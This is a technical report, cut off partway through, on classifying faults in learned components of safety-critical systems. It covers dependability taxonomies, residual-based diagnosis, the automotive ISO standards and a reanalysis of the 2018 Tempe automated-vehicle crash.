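# Fault classification and acceptability judgement for learned components in safety-critical systems

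## Fault diagnosis in conventional systems and what a learned component changes

Fault diagnosis is the branch of engineering that deals with detecting a fault in a machine, finding which part is responsible and judging how serious the fault is. It matters most in safety-critical systems, such as brakes and flight controls, whose failure can injure or kill. Engineers developed its methods for fully designed parts, such as a pressure sensor with a data sheet or a motor described by textbook equations.

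Many of these systems now also contain learned components, whose input-output behaviour is fitted to data rather than written out by designers. A common example is a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images. Its developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the detector's outputs mostly agree with the marks. When such a detector misses someone, engineers and regulators have to decide whether the miss shows a fault, what kind of fault it is, and whether the behaviour was acceptable, whereas for a pressure sensor the data sheet already gives most of the criteria for these decisions.

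### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) bases its definitions on the service a system delivers to its users, who may be people or other systems. A failure is the event in which that service stops being correct. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Suppose a solder joint in a brake controller cracks. The crack is the fault, the wrong pressure value it leaves in memory is the error, and the failure occurs when the car brakes too weakly. Many errors never cause a failure, because a fresh value overwrites the wrong one or a backup takes over. A fault can also lie dormant for years until a particular input, which the taxonomy calls an activation pattern, triggers it. The chain repeats from one level of a system to the next, so a sensor's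 failure is a fault for the brake controller, whose own failure is a fault for the car.

Failure is defined by what the system is for, and the written specification is only someone's description of that purpose, so a system can comply with its specification and still fail. In that case the fault lies in the specification, and people may recognise the failure only by its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can for this reason be "subjective and disputable". They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so identifying a fault also requires someone's judgement. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary chapter for system-safety engineers, defines a fault as a phenomenon in the causal history of a failure that engineers, or other specified persons, regard as anomalous or out of specification. Every failure has a long causal history, most of it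 normal, so engineers need a specification, or at least a settled idea of what counts as anomalous, before they can identify the fault.

Standards define fault, error and failure differently, and sometimes put them in the opposite order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, so the error comes first. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the reliability engineer Marvin Rausand's definitions to ships. In these definitions, an error is a discrepancy that may cause a failure, and a fault is the state in which the item can no longer do its job, often because it has just failed. From here on, this report uses the order of the 2004 taxonomy, in which the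 fault is the cause, the error is the wrong internal state or output, and the failure is the loss of the required service.

In control engineering, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property of the system from its acceptable, usual or standard condition. This definition is practical because engineers can find faults by measurement. It works only if someone has already specified the acceptable condition and how far the system may deviate from it.

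### Random and systematic faults

The 2004 taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints and identifies 31 likely combinations. Diagnosis relies heavily on the division between random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from wear, radiation and similar physical processes. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, defines a *Random Failure* as one whose occurrence nobody can predict with certainty, although its rate may be predictable. A manufacturer can measure the rate by testing a thousand valves, for example. Systematic failures come from the design. Khlaaf gives the example of two threads that wrongly access the same variable at the same moment, and cites ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, for the rule that only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar removes the cause.

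Random hardware failures and design faults need different protections. Running two identical computers side by side protects well against random failures, since hardware parts mostly fail independently, but if the program contains a reproducible mistake, both computers will make it together. Avižienis and colleagues therefore call for design diversity, in which separate teams produce separate designs for the same function. They make an exception for what they call elusive faults, which are activated by rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Most of the faults left in large, complex software are of this kind, and retrying from a saved earlier state often gets past them. A design fault can therefore look much like a random one to the system's operators.

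### How conventional diagnosis works

The oldest method is to watch a measured quantity and raise an alarm when it leaves a fixed range. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, grants that this is simple and reliable, but it reacts only after a fairly large change and usually cannot show which part is at fault. Model-based diagnosis adds a prediction. The engineer runs a mathematical model of the process alongside the real thing and feeds both the same input. The difference between the measured output y and the predicted output ŷ is the residual:

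r = y − ŷ

If the model matches the healthy process, the residual r contains only measurement noise and the effects of faults. In detection, the diagnostic program compares r with a threshold set above the noise, and a crossing means that a fault is present. Isolation then uses the pattern across several residuals, each built from different signals, to locate the faulty part. Finally, identification estimates how large the fault is and how it develops over time.

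In an illustrative example, two sensors measure the same brake pressure, each with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. Because the variances of independent noise add, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71 bar. The engineer sets the alarm threshold at four standard deviations, about 2.8 bar. If the noise is normally distributed, roughly one healthy comparison in 16,000 exceeds the threshold by chance. An engineer who finds this too many can require several in a row before raising an alarm. If one sensor drifts by 6 bar, the difference settles around 6 bar, far above the threshold, and the alarm comes almost at once. Two readings alone cannot show which sensor drifted, but adding a third sensor makes this possible. If A disagrees with both B and C, while B and C agree, then A is the faulty one.

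A physical calculation can replace the third sensor. A force of 1,000 newtons on a piston of 4 square centimetres produces 25 bar, so if the force is known and a sensor shows 31 bar, the calculation is enough to identify the sensor as faulty. IFAC calls this analytic redundancy.

The method can miss some faults. A drift of 1.5 bar crosses the threshold in only about 3% of comparisons, so it could go undetected for a long time. Worse, if something raises both sensors' readings by 6 bar, the difference stays near zero. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of ISO 26262, includes almost the same case in its definitions. In that example, two temperature sensors check each other, and a difference of 5 °C or more counts as a fault. A common mode failure there is one in which both sensors go wrong but their readings stay less than 5 °C apart.

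Isermann describes a real application, the valve that regulates cabin pressure in a passenger aircraft. Two electric motors can drive it, one of them on standby, and the controller needs to know when to switch. Four residuals come from the motor's own equations. The first one is

r₁ = U − R·I − k·ω

where U is the voltage, I the current, ω the speed of the rotor, R the electrical resistance and k a magnetic constant. In a healthy motor the terms cancel. The second residual balances the motor's torque against friction and load and does not use the voltage; the third combines the two equations so that the current drops out; and the fourth compares the position of the valve flap with that of the rotor, through a gear ratio of 2,500. The equations then imply a different signature for each sensor that develops a constant offset:

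| Sensor with an offset | r₁ (electrical) | r₂ (mechanical) | r₃ (combined) | r₄ (gear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | changes | stays | changes | stays |
| Current | changes | changes | stays | stays |
| Flap position | stays | changes | changes | changes |

The same program also estimates the resistance, the magnetic constant and the friction from the measurements, because a rise in resistance is a fault with a physical meaning. Some faults have similar patterns, such as a rise in resistance and an offset in the voltage sensor, which differ in only one symptom. Even so, the system could tell ten faults apart using eight symptoms and a set of rules, running on a cheap microcontroller.

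Engineers also reason about faults before any have occurred. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would do to the system. A fault tree instead starts from an unwanted event, such as "no braking force", and breaks it down through AND and OR gates into combinations of smaller events, so that a team with failure rates for the parts can calculate a rate for the unwanted event. Both techniques need a list of the parts and the distinct ways each can fail. Isermann notes that even for ordinary machinery, classical fault trees did not work well for diagnosis, because they treat each event as either present or absent, while real faults and symptoms come in degrees.

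### A pedestrian detector under the same procedure

Automated driving is the clearest test case. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its developers intend it to work. Khlaaf sees the purpose of an ODD as setting limits within which assessors can look for hazards, and wants to extend the idea to AI systems in general.

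Imagine an ADS inside its ODD at dusk. A man in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van. The detector gives each candidate object a score between 0 and 1, and the rest of the software treats anything above 0.5 as a person. The man scores 0.31 and the car does not slow down. (These numbers too are made up.)

Diagnosis should start from a predicted value, but none is available in operation. The correct answer was "a person, here", but the car can get that answer only from its detector and other onboard sources. Marked images supplied a reference during development, but nobody marks images from the road until someone reviews the recording afterwards. Other sources can be useful partial substitutes. A laser scanner may register a solid object in the same place, and a pedestrian whom the detector found a tenth of a second ago cannot have vanished. The difference between two such sources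 is a real residual, but it can miss faults that affect both, as with the temperature sensors. If both sources have trouble with dark clothing, or if two detectors learned from similar images, they can both miss the man, leaving a residual of zero.

The detector's threshold also differs in kind from the brake's. In the brake example, the 2.8 bar threshold came from the noise of healthy sensors, and a reading beyond it was a deviation that the design did not permit. The detector's threshold of 0.5 is a setting that trades missed people against braking for shadows, and a score of 0.31 does not measure how wrong the detector was. It is also not obvious that this miss was unpermitted, because the developers knew from testing that the detector would miss some fraction of people and released it anyway. Any limit on misses has to be statistical, capping their frequency under stated conditions.

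Engineers trying to isolate the fault then find no faulty part. The camera works, the memory passes its tests, the processor carried out every multiplication correctly and the code ran as designed. An identical computer given the recorded image will normally produce 0.31 again. The event is therefore hard to place under ISO 26262, the car industry's main fault standard. ISO limits the standard's scope to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and the earlier edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), excluded nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it has malfunctioned. Safety engineers have since adopted the term functional insufficiency for a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken.

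A sensor that has drifted was healthy on Monday and is faulty on Tuesday. The detector was the same before, during and after the miss. Its weakness is a tendency over inputs, and one can write it as a conditional probability:

m(S) = P(score < 0.5 | a person is present and the scene belongs to S)

Here S is a set of scenes chosen by the analyst. The scene with the man at dusk belongs to the set with people in dark coats, the set with people half hidden by vehicles, the set at dusk, and every overlap of the three. Suppose the detector misses 2% of people overall, 5% at dusk, and 30% of those at dusk in dark coats beside a van. It is unclear which of these is "the fault". Under the 2004 taxonomy, the scene was an activation pattern for a dormant development fault. That description is reasonable but incomplete, because the taxonomy depends on an investigator eventually being able to state the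 pattern, and here any statement of it is a guess about where the boundary lies between images that activate the fault and images that do not.

The detector also has no single part to replace. In the cabin-pressure motor, R was the resistance of the windings, so a mechanic who saw R change knew where to look. The detector has millions of parameters, each of which contributes a little to its response to many different images, and in general no single parameter is responsible for its weakness with dark coats. The developers can add dusk scenes to the training data and fit the parameters again. Replacing a pressure sensor leaves the rest of the car unchanged, but refitting the detector changes many parameters at once, and the new version may miss people whom the old one found.

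### How much of the difference is new

Ordinary software is a fairer comparison for the detector than a pressure sensor is. The detector looks completely different from the sensor, but several of those differences are smaller between the detector and ordinary software.

On loose gravel, a locked wheel can dig in and stop a car sooner than a rolling one. If the programmers of an anti-lock braking system never thought of gravel, their program releases the brakes exactly as written, the car takes longer to stop, and every hardware test passes. Here too, nothing in the car supplied a reference for the right behaviour, and the fault lies in what people failed to ask for. The older literature covers such cases. Avižienis and colleagues list omissions and unwarranted assumptions among specification faults, and *Definitions and Terminology* has a separate category for requirements errors, in which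 the world a system meets differs from the one its specification describes. Sitorus and colleagues point out that on ships whose propulsion, navigation and collision avoidance come from different suppliers, failures can emerge even when each subsystem works correctly. Conventional systems also contain numbers that somebody tuned after the program was finished. ISO 26262 calls these calibration data and includes engine characteristic diagrams among its examples. Isermann was already listing neural networks in 2004 as one way to match symptoms to faults.

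A learned component does seem to change how engineers trace a failure back to its source. Once somebody has noticed the gravel problem, an engineer can write the missing requirement in a sentence, find the lines of code that release the brakes, and work out from the program's structure which other functions a change could disturb. An engineer can also write "detect people in dark coats at dusk" as a requirement for a learned component, but no lines of code correspond to it, and the network's structure gives little help in predicting what else a change would affect.

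| | Pressure sensor | Hand-written brake software | Learned pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines correct output | Physical quantity with a tolerance | Written requirements, often with gaps | Marked examples and a general aim |
| What an investigator looks for | A part that has changed | A missing requirement or a wrong line | A set of scenes with too many misses |
| What a repair alters | One part | Some lines and whatever depends on them | Potentially the response to any image |

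In practice, the middle and right-hand columns differ mostly in degree. A large program that many people have patched over twenty years can be nearly as hard to predict as a network, and fixing one bug in conventional software can cause another. Only the last two rows come close to a difference in kind.

Khlaaf goes further and argues that hardware safety techniques, such as failure mode analysis and fault trees, are not suitable for AI-based systems at all, because they assume parts with measurable rates of random failure, whereas a learned model fails systematically and in ways that emerge from the whole system. The point about failure rates is convincing. If a reliability engineer enters "detector fails, once in 10⁷ hours" in a fault tree, no physical process underlies that number, and it changes as soon as the car moves to a city with darker streets. Khlaaf's appeal to the non-deterministic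 behaviour of machine-learning models is less convincing for a component like this one, since a network with fixed parameters will ordinarily give the same answer for the same image. But nobody controls the order in which traffic scenes arrive, so a systematic weakness produces misses that look random across a fleet, much as elusive software faults do. Analysts can count these misses and estimate a rate for a given mix of scenes. The older techniques also remain useful for the camera, the wiring and the power supply, which still fail randomly, and an investigator has to rule those out before blaming the network.

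The standards bodies have only begun to adjust their vocabulary. IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, covers electronic safety systems across industry. Its second edition dates from 2010, and the International Electrotechnical Commission has circulated a draft of the third for a vote. The draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for classes of software technology, with artificial intelligence as the named example.

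Most of the public evidence on how people deal with these problems comes from driving. Factories and chemical plants also use learned components, but their operators seldom have to tell outsiders what went wrong. Automated driving systems (ADS) operate on public roads among people who never agreed to take part. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving an ADS, and it publishes the reports. Recall notices are also public. The vehicles' cameras and other sensors record the moments before an event, giving investigators data that a factory machine may not provide. Developers who want permission to expand also have a motive to publish their methods. The resulting record over-represents American roads and the events that companies had to report.

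## Classes of fault in learned components

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supply most of the car industry's vocabulary for describing what went wrong in an event. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to components that use AI. A single event can fall under all three, but each leads engineers to different analyses and remedies.

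### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Under ISO 26262, developers rate every hazardous event for severity, for exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause harm) and for controllability (how easily a driver can prevent the harm). A table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development. Combinations below A get the label QM (quality management), which means ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements to the company's ordinary quality control.

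ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), starts from functional insufficiencies. Its scope, quoted in Simkin (2021), says these can lie in the specification of the vehicle's intended behaviour, or in the specification or performance of one of its electronic elements. For example, a specification is insufficient if it doesn't require the pedestrian detector to find people beside parked vans. If it does require this but the detector still misses 30% of them at dusk, the detector's performance is insufficient. Either insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition occurs, such as a man in a dark coat stepping out. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

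ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different ratings of the same event. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver-assistance feature for hands-free driving on motorways. The perception software mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself, and so offers the feature there. The ISO 26262 analysis rates severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, which results in QM. It lists the safety goal as "not safety relevant", on the grounds that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on in the right place. The ISO 21448 analysis gives the same severity and controllability ratings, but requires a further assessment of the remaining risk because both are above zero.

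Much of the disagreement comes from exposure, which the ISO 21448 screening leaves out. In the ISO 26262 table, the same event with exposure 4 would rate ASIL B. Engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm devised the example as an illustration and assumed that the remaining risk would be too high, so it is not evidence of how often QM components cause harm. It does show that we can conclude little about a learned component from its QM label. A driver who trusts the offer may also be less able to correct it than the controllability rating implies.

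*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. An engineer can classify the detector's misses as a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448, but that classification does little to show whether to look for the cause in the images, their annotations or the network.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and its chain of causes

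ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers undesired vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. ISO 21448 is meant for functions that depend on sensing the surroundings, so it leaves out some components that ISO/PAS 8800 covers, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

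ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 can apply to different parts of a single component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while a hand-written routine that prepares its input stays under ISO 26262, even though both belong to the same AI system. If a routine that resizes the camera image distorts it, the detector may miss a person even though the network is as good as its developers intended.

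Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 has three parts, on a cause-and-effect chain, on classes of root cause and on classifying errors by their safety impact. ISO sells the text, and the free preview prints only these headings, so the exact class names are not public. Work by people close to the standard gives a good idea of the chain. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, published a version of it before leading the drafting of the standard. Applied to the man at dusk, it has six links:

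1. The training images contain few people in dark coats (the cause).
2. The trained model responds weakly to such people (the insufficiency).
3. A man in a dark coat steps out at dusk (the triggering condition).
4. The model gives him a score of 0.31 (the erroneous output).
5. Later processing, such as a plausibility check against the laser scanner, fails to make up for the error.
6. The car does not brake (the unsafe action).

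Burton builds on the 2004 taxonomy. In its terms, the insufficiency is the fault, the score is the error and the lack of braking is the failure. A fault in the computer that runs the model can start a similar chain, but Burton leaves this to ISO 26262 and IEC 61508.

Skoglund and colleagues name the safety requirements, the datasets and the design of the model as the places to look for root causes. These can overlap. UL, a testing and certification company, gives the example of a training set that contains no images of a certain animal, so the model misses the animal on the road. The dataset is incomplete, but UL traces this to an insufficient specification, since nobody listed the animal among the things the data had to contain. Tracing the fault back to the specification leads an investigator to check what else it omits, rather than only adding images of that animal to the dataset.

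The classification by safety impact probably separates errors that can contribute to a hazard from errors that cannot. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists a requirement from the standard to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors". Burton counts a wrong output as a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it and an unsafe action can follow. Whether a given wrong output is dangerous can therefore depend on the vehicle.

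*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing driving automation, models a detector whose output goes to a tracker, a program that follows each object from frame to frame. The tracker can bridge up to c missed detections in a row. Suppose c is 3 and the detector misses a person in five successive frames. If the tracker was already following the person, it covers the first three frames and loses the person for the last two. If the misses come before the person is first detected, the tracker has nothing to extend, and the person is missing from its output in all five frames. The impact of the detector's errors therefore depends on their order as well as their number.

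ISO has not settled the vocabulary. Simkin quotes an earlier scope for ISO/PAS 8800 that listed functional insufficiencies, classic systematic faults and random hardware faults. The published scope replaced "functional insufficiencies" with "output insufficiencies" and "faults" with "errors". The draft scope of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a planned series of full ISO standards, uses only the term "AI errors". ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800:2024 as due for revision since February 2026. Anyone who classifies an event under one of these terms should record which edition the term came from.

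A fourth document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, sorts components rather than faults. It applies across industries and uses two scales. The usage level records what the AI does, for example whether it makes decisions inside a safety function or only helps engineers during development. The technology class records how far existing safety standards apply. Existing standards suffice for Class I. They do not suffice for Class II, but engineers can find other methods to show the necessary properties. No adequate methods are known for Class III. These scales help an investigator ask whether the developers used suitable methods before the event, but they do not identify what went wrong. ISO/PAS 8800 draws on TR 5469 without adopting its classes.

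### A working list of classes

An investigator needs finer categories than malfunction and insufficiency. The list below uses the pedestrian detector throughout. The list's right-hand column is an interpretation of the standards' public wording, and some entries could reasonably be classified differently.

| Class | Example | Likely place in the ISO schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong requirement | Nobody asked for detection of people half hidden by vans | Specification insufficiency (ISO 21448) |
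| Gap in the data | The training set has few dark coats at dusk | Output insufficiency (ISO/PAS 8800) |
| Label errors | The people marking images skipped anyone half hidden | Output insufficiency (ISO/PAS 8800) |
| Training or code bug | The training program mirrors images but not the marked boxes | Systematic error (ISO/PAS 8800) |
| Limit of the model | The network shrinks images until distant people are a few pixels tall | Performance insufficiency (ISO 21448), output insufficiency (ISO/PAS 8800) |
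| Shift between training and operation | A new camera supplier changes how dark cloth appears | Output insufficiency (ISO/PAS 8800) |
| Hardware fault | Radiation flips a bit in a stored parameter | Random hardware failure (ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800) |
| Mismatch between components | The detector measures distance from the camera, the braking software from the bumper | Systematic fault (ISO 26262) |
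| Human or organisational contribution | Testers notice the misses but nobody can delay the release | Largely outside, apart from foreseeable misuse |

Missing requirements are easy to overlook because the requirement usually exists in some form. Burton's example, "detect a pedestrian in the road", leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. If developers don't specify these points, the training set in effect determines them.

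Data gaps, label errors and model limits all cause a detector to miss people. Engineers can seldom tell from one missed person which is responsible, but the remedies differ. With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 80 metres appears about 21 pixels tall. If the network shrinks the image's width and height fourfold to save time, the person is only about 5 pixels tall, and thousands of extra photographs will not restore the lost detail. If the labels are wrong instead, adding photographs labelled in the same way will reinforce the error.

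Whether an event shows a data gap or a shift depends on what the developers promised. If the operational design domain included snow at release but the training set had none, the data had a gap. If the company later sent the cars to a snowier city, conditions shifted, and somebody also approved the move. Skoglund and colleagues, who studied a learned component that estimates the charge left in a car battery, warn that training data cannot guarantee validity for future conditions. A battery's behaviour also changes as it ages. If the estimate is too low, the charger may keep charging, and the overcharged battery can release gas into the passenger compartment.

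The battery study also shows that a symptom may reveal little about its cause. An ordinary sensor can fail by going out of range, developing a constant offset, sticking at one value or oscillating. Skoglund and colleagues point out that an estimator with poor or outdated training data can contribute to the same symptoms. For example, a constant offset might come from a damaged voltage sensor or from a model that was never trained on data from an old battery.

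The effects of hardware faults in a learned component vary enormously. Suppose a network's parameters are stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, as they often are, and one of them is 0.5. Flipping its lowest bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, which would almost never matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the value to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸ and can ruin every output that depends on it. Engineers test how such faults affect a component by injecting them, either flipping bits or holding a signal at 0 or 1. Replaying the recorded image helps identify a hardware fault, because a fault-free computer running the original parameters will normally give a different answer.

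A fault often has human and organisational contributions as well as a technical class. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which extends failure mode and effects analysis to AI, includes unclear escalation paths, weak change control and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily), all of which affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure. It also treats adversarial attacks and changes to a data format or programming interface as failures in their own right. Adversarial attacks deserve a separate class where somebody has deliberately manipulated the input. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) applies the Swiss cheese model to an automated-driving crash. In that model, an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up, so the analyst expects to find more than one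 weakness.

### What programmers' bug records add

Researchers have also derived fault classes from bugs that programmers reported. The best-known attempt is *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020) by Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues. They read 1,059 items: code changes and issue reports from the software-sharing site GitHub, and questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. All concerned software built with TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular deep-learning toolkits of the time. They then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who described faults that had not appeared in the written material.

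The resulting tree has five main branches: the model, the tensors (arrays of numbers that pass through a network) and inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and the use of the toolkits' programming interfaces. A separate group of 21 developers then checked the tree in a survey. For 13 of the 15 categories surveyed, at least half of the developers had encountered such a fault.

The method favours faults that programmers notice during development, such as a crash caused by incompatible array shapes, which prompts a forum question within minutes. A detector that fails only beside vans at dusk may never prompt one, and a manager's decision to release it will not. The counts therefore give little information about which faults injure people. The interviews partly corrected for this, which suggests that public code records alone give a poor picture of the training and data problems practitioners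 meet.

The collections of bugs that researchers use to test fault-finding tools may not represent real bugs well. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues examined 490 faults from five such collections. Of the 314 they judged suitable for study, only 18.5% met their conditions for realism, such as matching the original bug report. They succeeded in 52% of their attempts to reproduce faults. The 2020 categories remain a useful checklist for the "training or code bug" row, but a tool's success on such a collection is weak evidence that it would find the cause of a road event. The broader list in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also covers newer systems by adding failures in planning and in communication between AI agents.

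### The Tempe crash under the three schemes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe. A human operator was at the wheel to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

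| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (laser scanner) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
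| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car was then about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour, a speed from which it needs about 28 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. However, the system never identified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her label, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object with no known motion, although she had been moving steadily across the road for several seconds.

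At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that this would no longer work and began what Uber called action suppression. This held back emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and the operator had time to take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car covered roughly 19 metres during that second, and the warning sounded only when it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also set Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

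The operator had spent much of the trip glancing down at a show on her phone, and looked up about a second before the collision. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and connected all three to the company's safety culture. A few months before the collision, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

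The current versions of the ISO schemes all came out after the crash, so Uber could not have applied them. Applied to the crash in hindsight, they classify the faults as follows.

| Finding | Class | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provision for crossing away from a crosswalk | Missing requirement | No malfunction | Specification insufficiency | Cause in the requirements, if it shaped the model's task or data |
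| Changing labels | Data gap, label errors or model limit | No malfunction found | Performance insufficiency | Output insufficiency |
| Loss of her earlier positions | Mismatch between components | Systematic fault, if it contradicted the design | Specification insufficiency, if it followed the design | Outside, if hand-written |
| One-second delay in braking | Wrong requirement | No malfunction | Specification insufficiency | Outside, if hand-written |
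| Inattentive operator | Human and organisational | Bears on controllability | Foreseeable misuse | Outside |

The changing labels appear to be a failure of a learned component, but the NTSB did not trace them to training images, marks or network design, so their fault class remains undetermined. The system could in principle have tolerated them, because a tracker that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions could have predicted her path without classifying her. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes a tracker that hides some of the detector's errors, whereas in Tempe the tracking logic worsened the consequences of the unstable labels.

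The loss of Herzberg's earlier positions is the clearest case in which a fault's classification depends on documents rather than behaviour. The danger to her was the same whatever Uber's written design specified. If the design required the program to keep the position history, the program had a bug and ISO 26262 applies. If the design required the program to discard it, the same code was correct and the design was insufficient.

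The braking delay was a deliberate choice that relied on the operator. A severity and controllability rating that assumed an alert operator would have made that choice look far safer than it was. Anyone investigating only the car's learned components would have missed the delay, although removing it might have reduced the harm even if the labels had remained just as unstable.

### Whether "insufficiency" hides a defect

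The term "functional insufficiency" appeals to manufacturers because it lets them say truthfully that no part failed and no program departed from its design. To a jury or a newspaper reader, that can sound as if nothing was wrong. A court or regulator might still find a defect in the same car. Under US vehicle law, a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety can oblige the manufacturer to recall the vehicles, whether the cause was a broken wire or a failure to plan for people crossing mid-block. On this view, the engineering term shifts attention from what the product did to whether it matched the manufacturer's own design.

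Engineers can answer that the label exists to choose a remedy. If a detector fails because it has seen too few dark coats, it needs new photographs rather than a new processor, and the reverse is true if the processor is corrupting its memory. In Skoglund and colleagues' approach, the root cause of a failed test determines whether the developers change the requirements, the model, the dataset or the development process. The label also does not imply acceptance. ISO 21448 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to functional insufficiencies, so an insufficiency that creates such a risk fails the standard, much as it could fail the legal test.

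This answer is right about what the standards mean, but less convincing about how companies may use them. In the hands-off driving example, classification came before any remedy and affected how hard anyone looked. If the engineers had stopped at ISO 26262, the analysis would have ended with a QM rating and the words "not safety relevant". But the newer scheme can produce evidence against a manufacturer. Hawkins describes a requirement to record an AI system's known insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and to report them to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. If that record mentions people in dark coats at dusk and the company released the car without a countermeasure, "functional insufficiency" is a poor defence, because the record shows that the company knew of the problem.

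## Setting error limits for a learned component

A detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 in an hour. If 99.9% of its outputs are right, 36 are still wrong, but most of these do no harm because the tracker bridges a gap of a frame or two. Engineers therefore usually set a tolerable rate of wrong outputs and treat the component as faulty or insufficient when it exceeds that rate, since counting each wrong output as a fault would make every vehicle faulty within minutes.

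The hard part is justifying the rate. Choosing 95% because the current model achieves it does not show that 95% is safe. A more defensible method starts from the rate of harm that people will tolerate from the whole system. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts and turn the learned component's share into a limit they can test.

### From a tolerable rate of harm to a limit per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the method to an aircraft warning system. A camera films the ground ahead as the aircraft taxis, a neural network is used to detect "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew when they approach a restricted area. The pilots are still responsible for spotting the signs, so the alert is only a second layer of protection. An earlier safety assessment therefore rated a malfunction of the system as minor, and US aviation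 guidance allows up to 10⁻³ such events per flight hour.

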